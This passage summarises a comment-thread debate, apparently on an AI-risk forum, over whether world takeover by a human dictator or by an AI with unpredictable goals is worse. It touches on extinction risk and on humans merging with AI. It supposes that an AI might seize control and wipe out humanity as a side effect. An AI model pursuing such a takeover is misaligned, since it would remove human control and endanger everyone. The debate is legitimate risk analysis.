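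The risk of extinction is another reason to prefer the human. One commenter argues that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might cause it as a side effect. Another replies that no human has ever had the power to replace everyone else, and that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. This commenter thinks Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with something he preferred. The first commenter answers that even then the survivors might one day build a better world, and that people mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear. One reply is that an uncaring dictator might find AI companions more satisfying than human ones.

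The two kinds of takeover may also be less distinct than the comparison suggests. Another commenter points out that anyone who seized the world would rely on AI to observe it, make decisions and carry them out, and might even connect their brain to an AI. If that person then reflected for the equivalent of millions of years, their former friends might find the resulting values no easier to recognise than a machine's.
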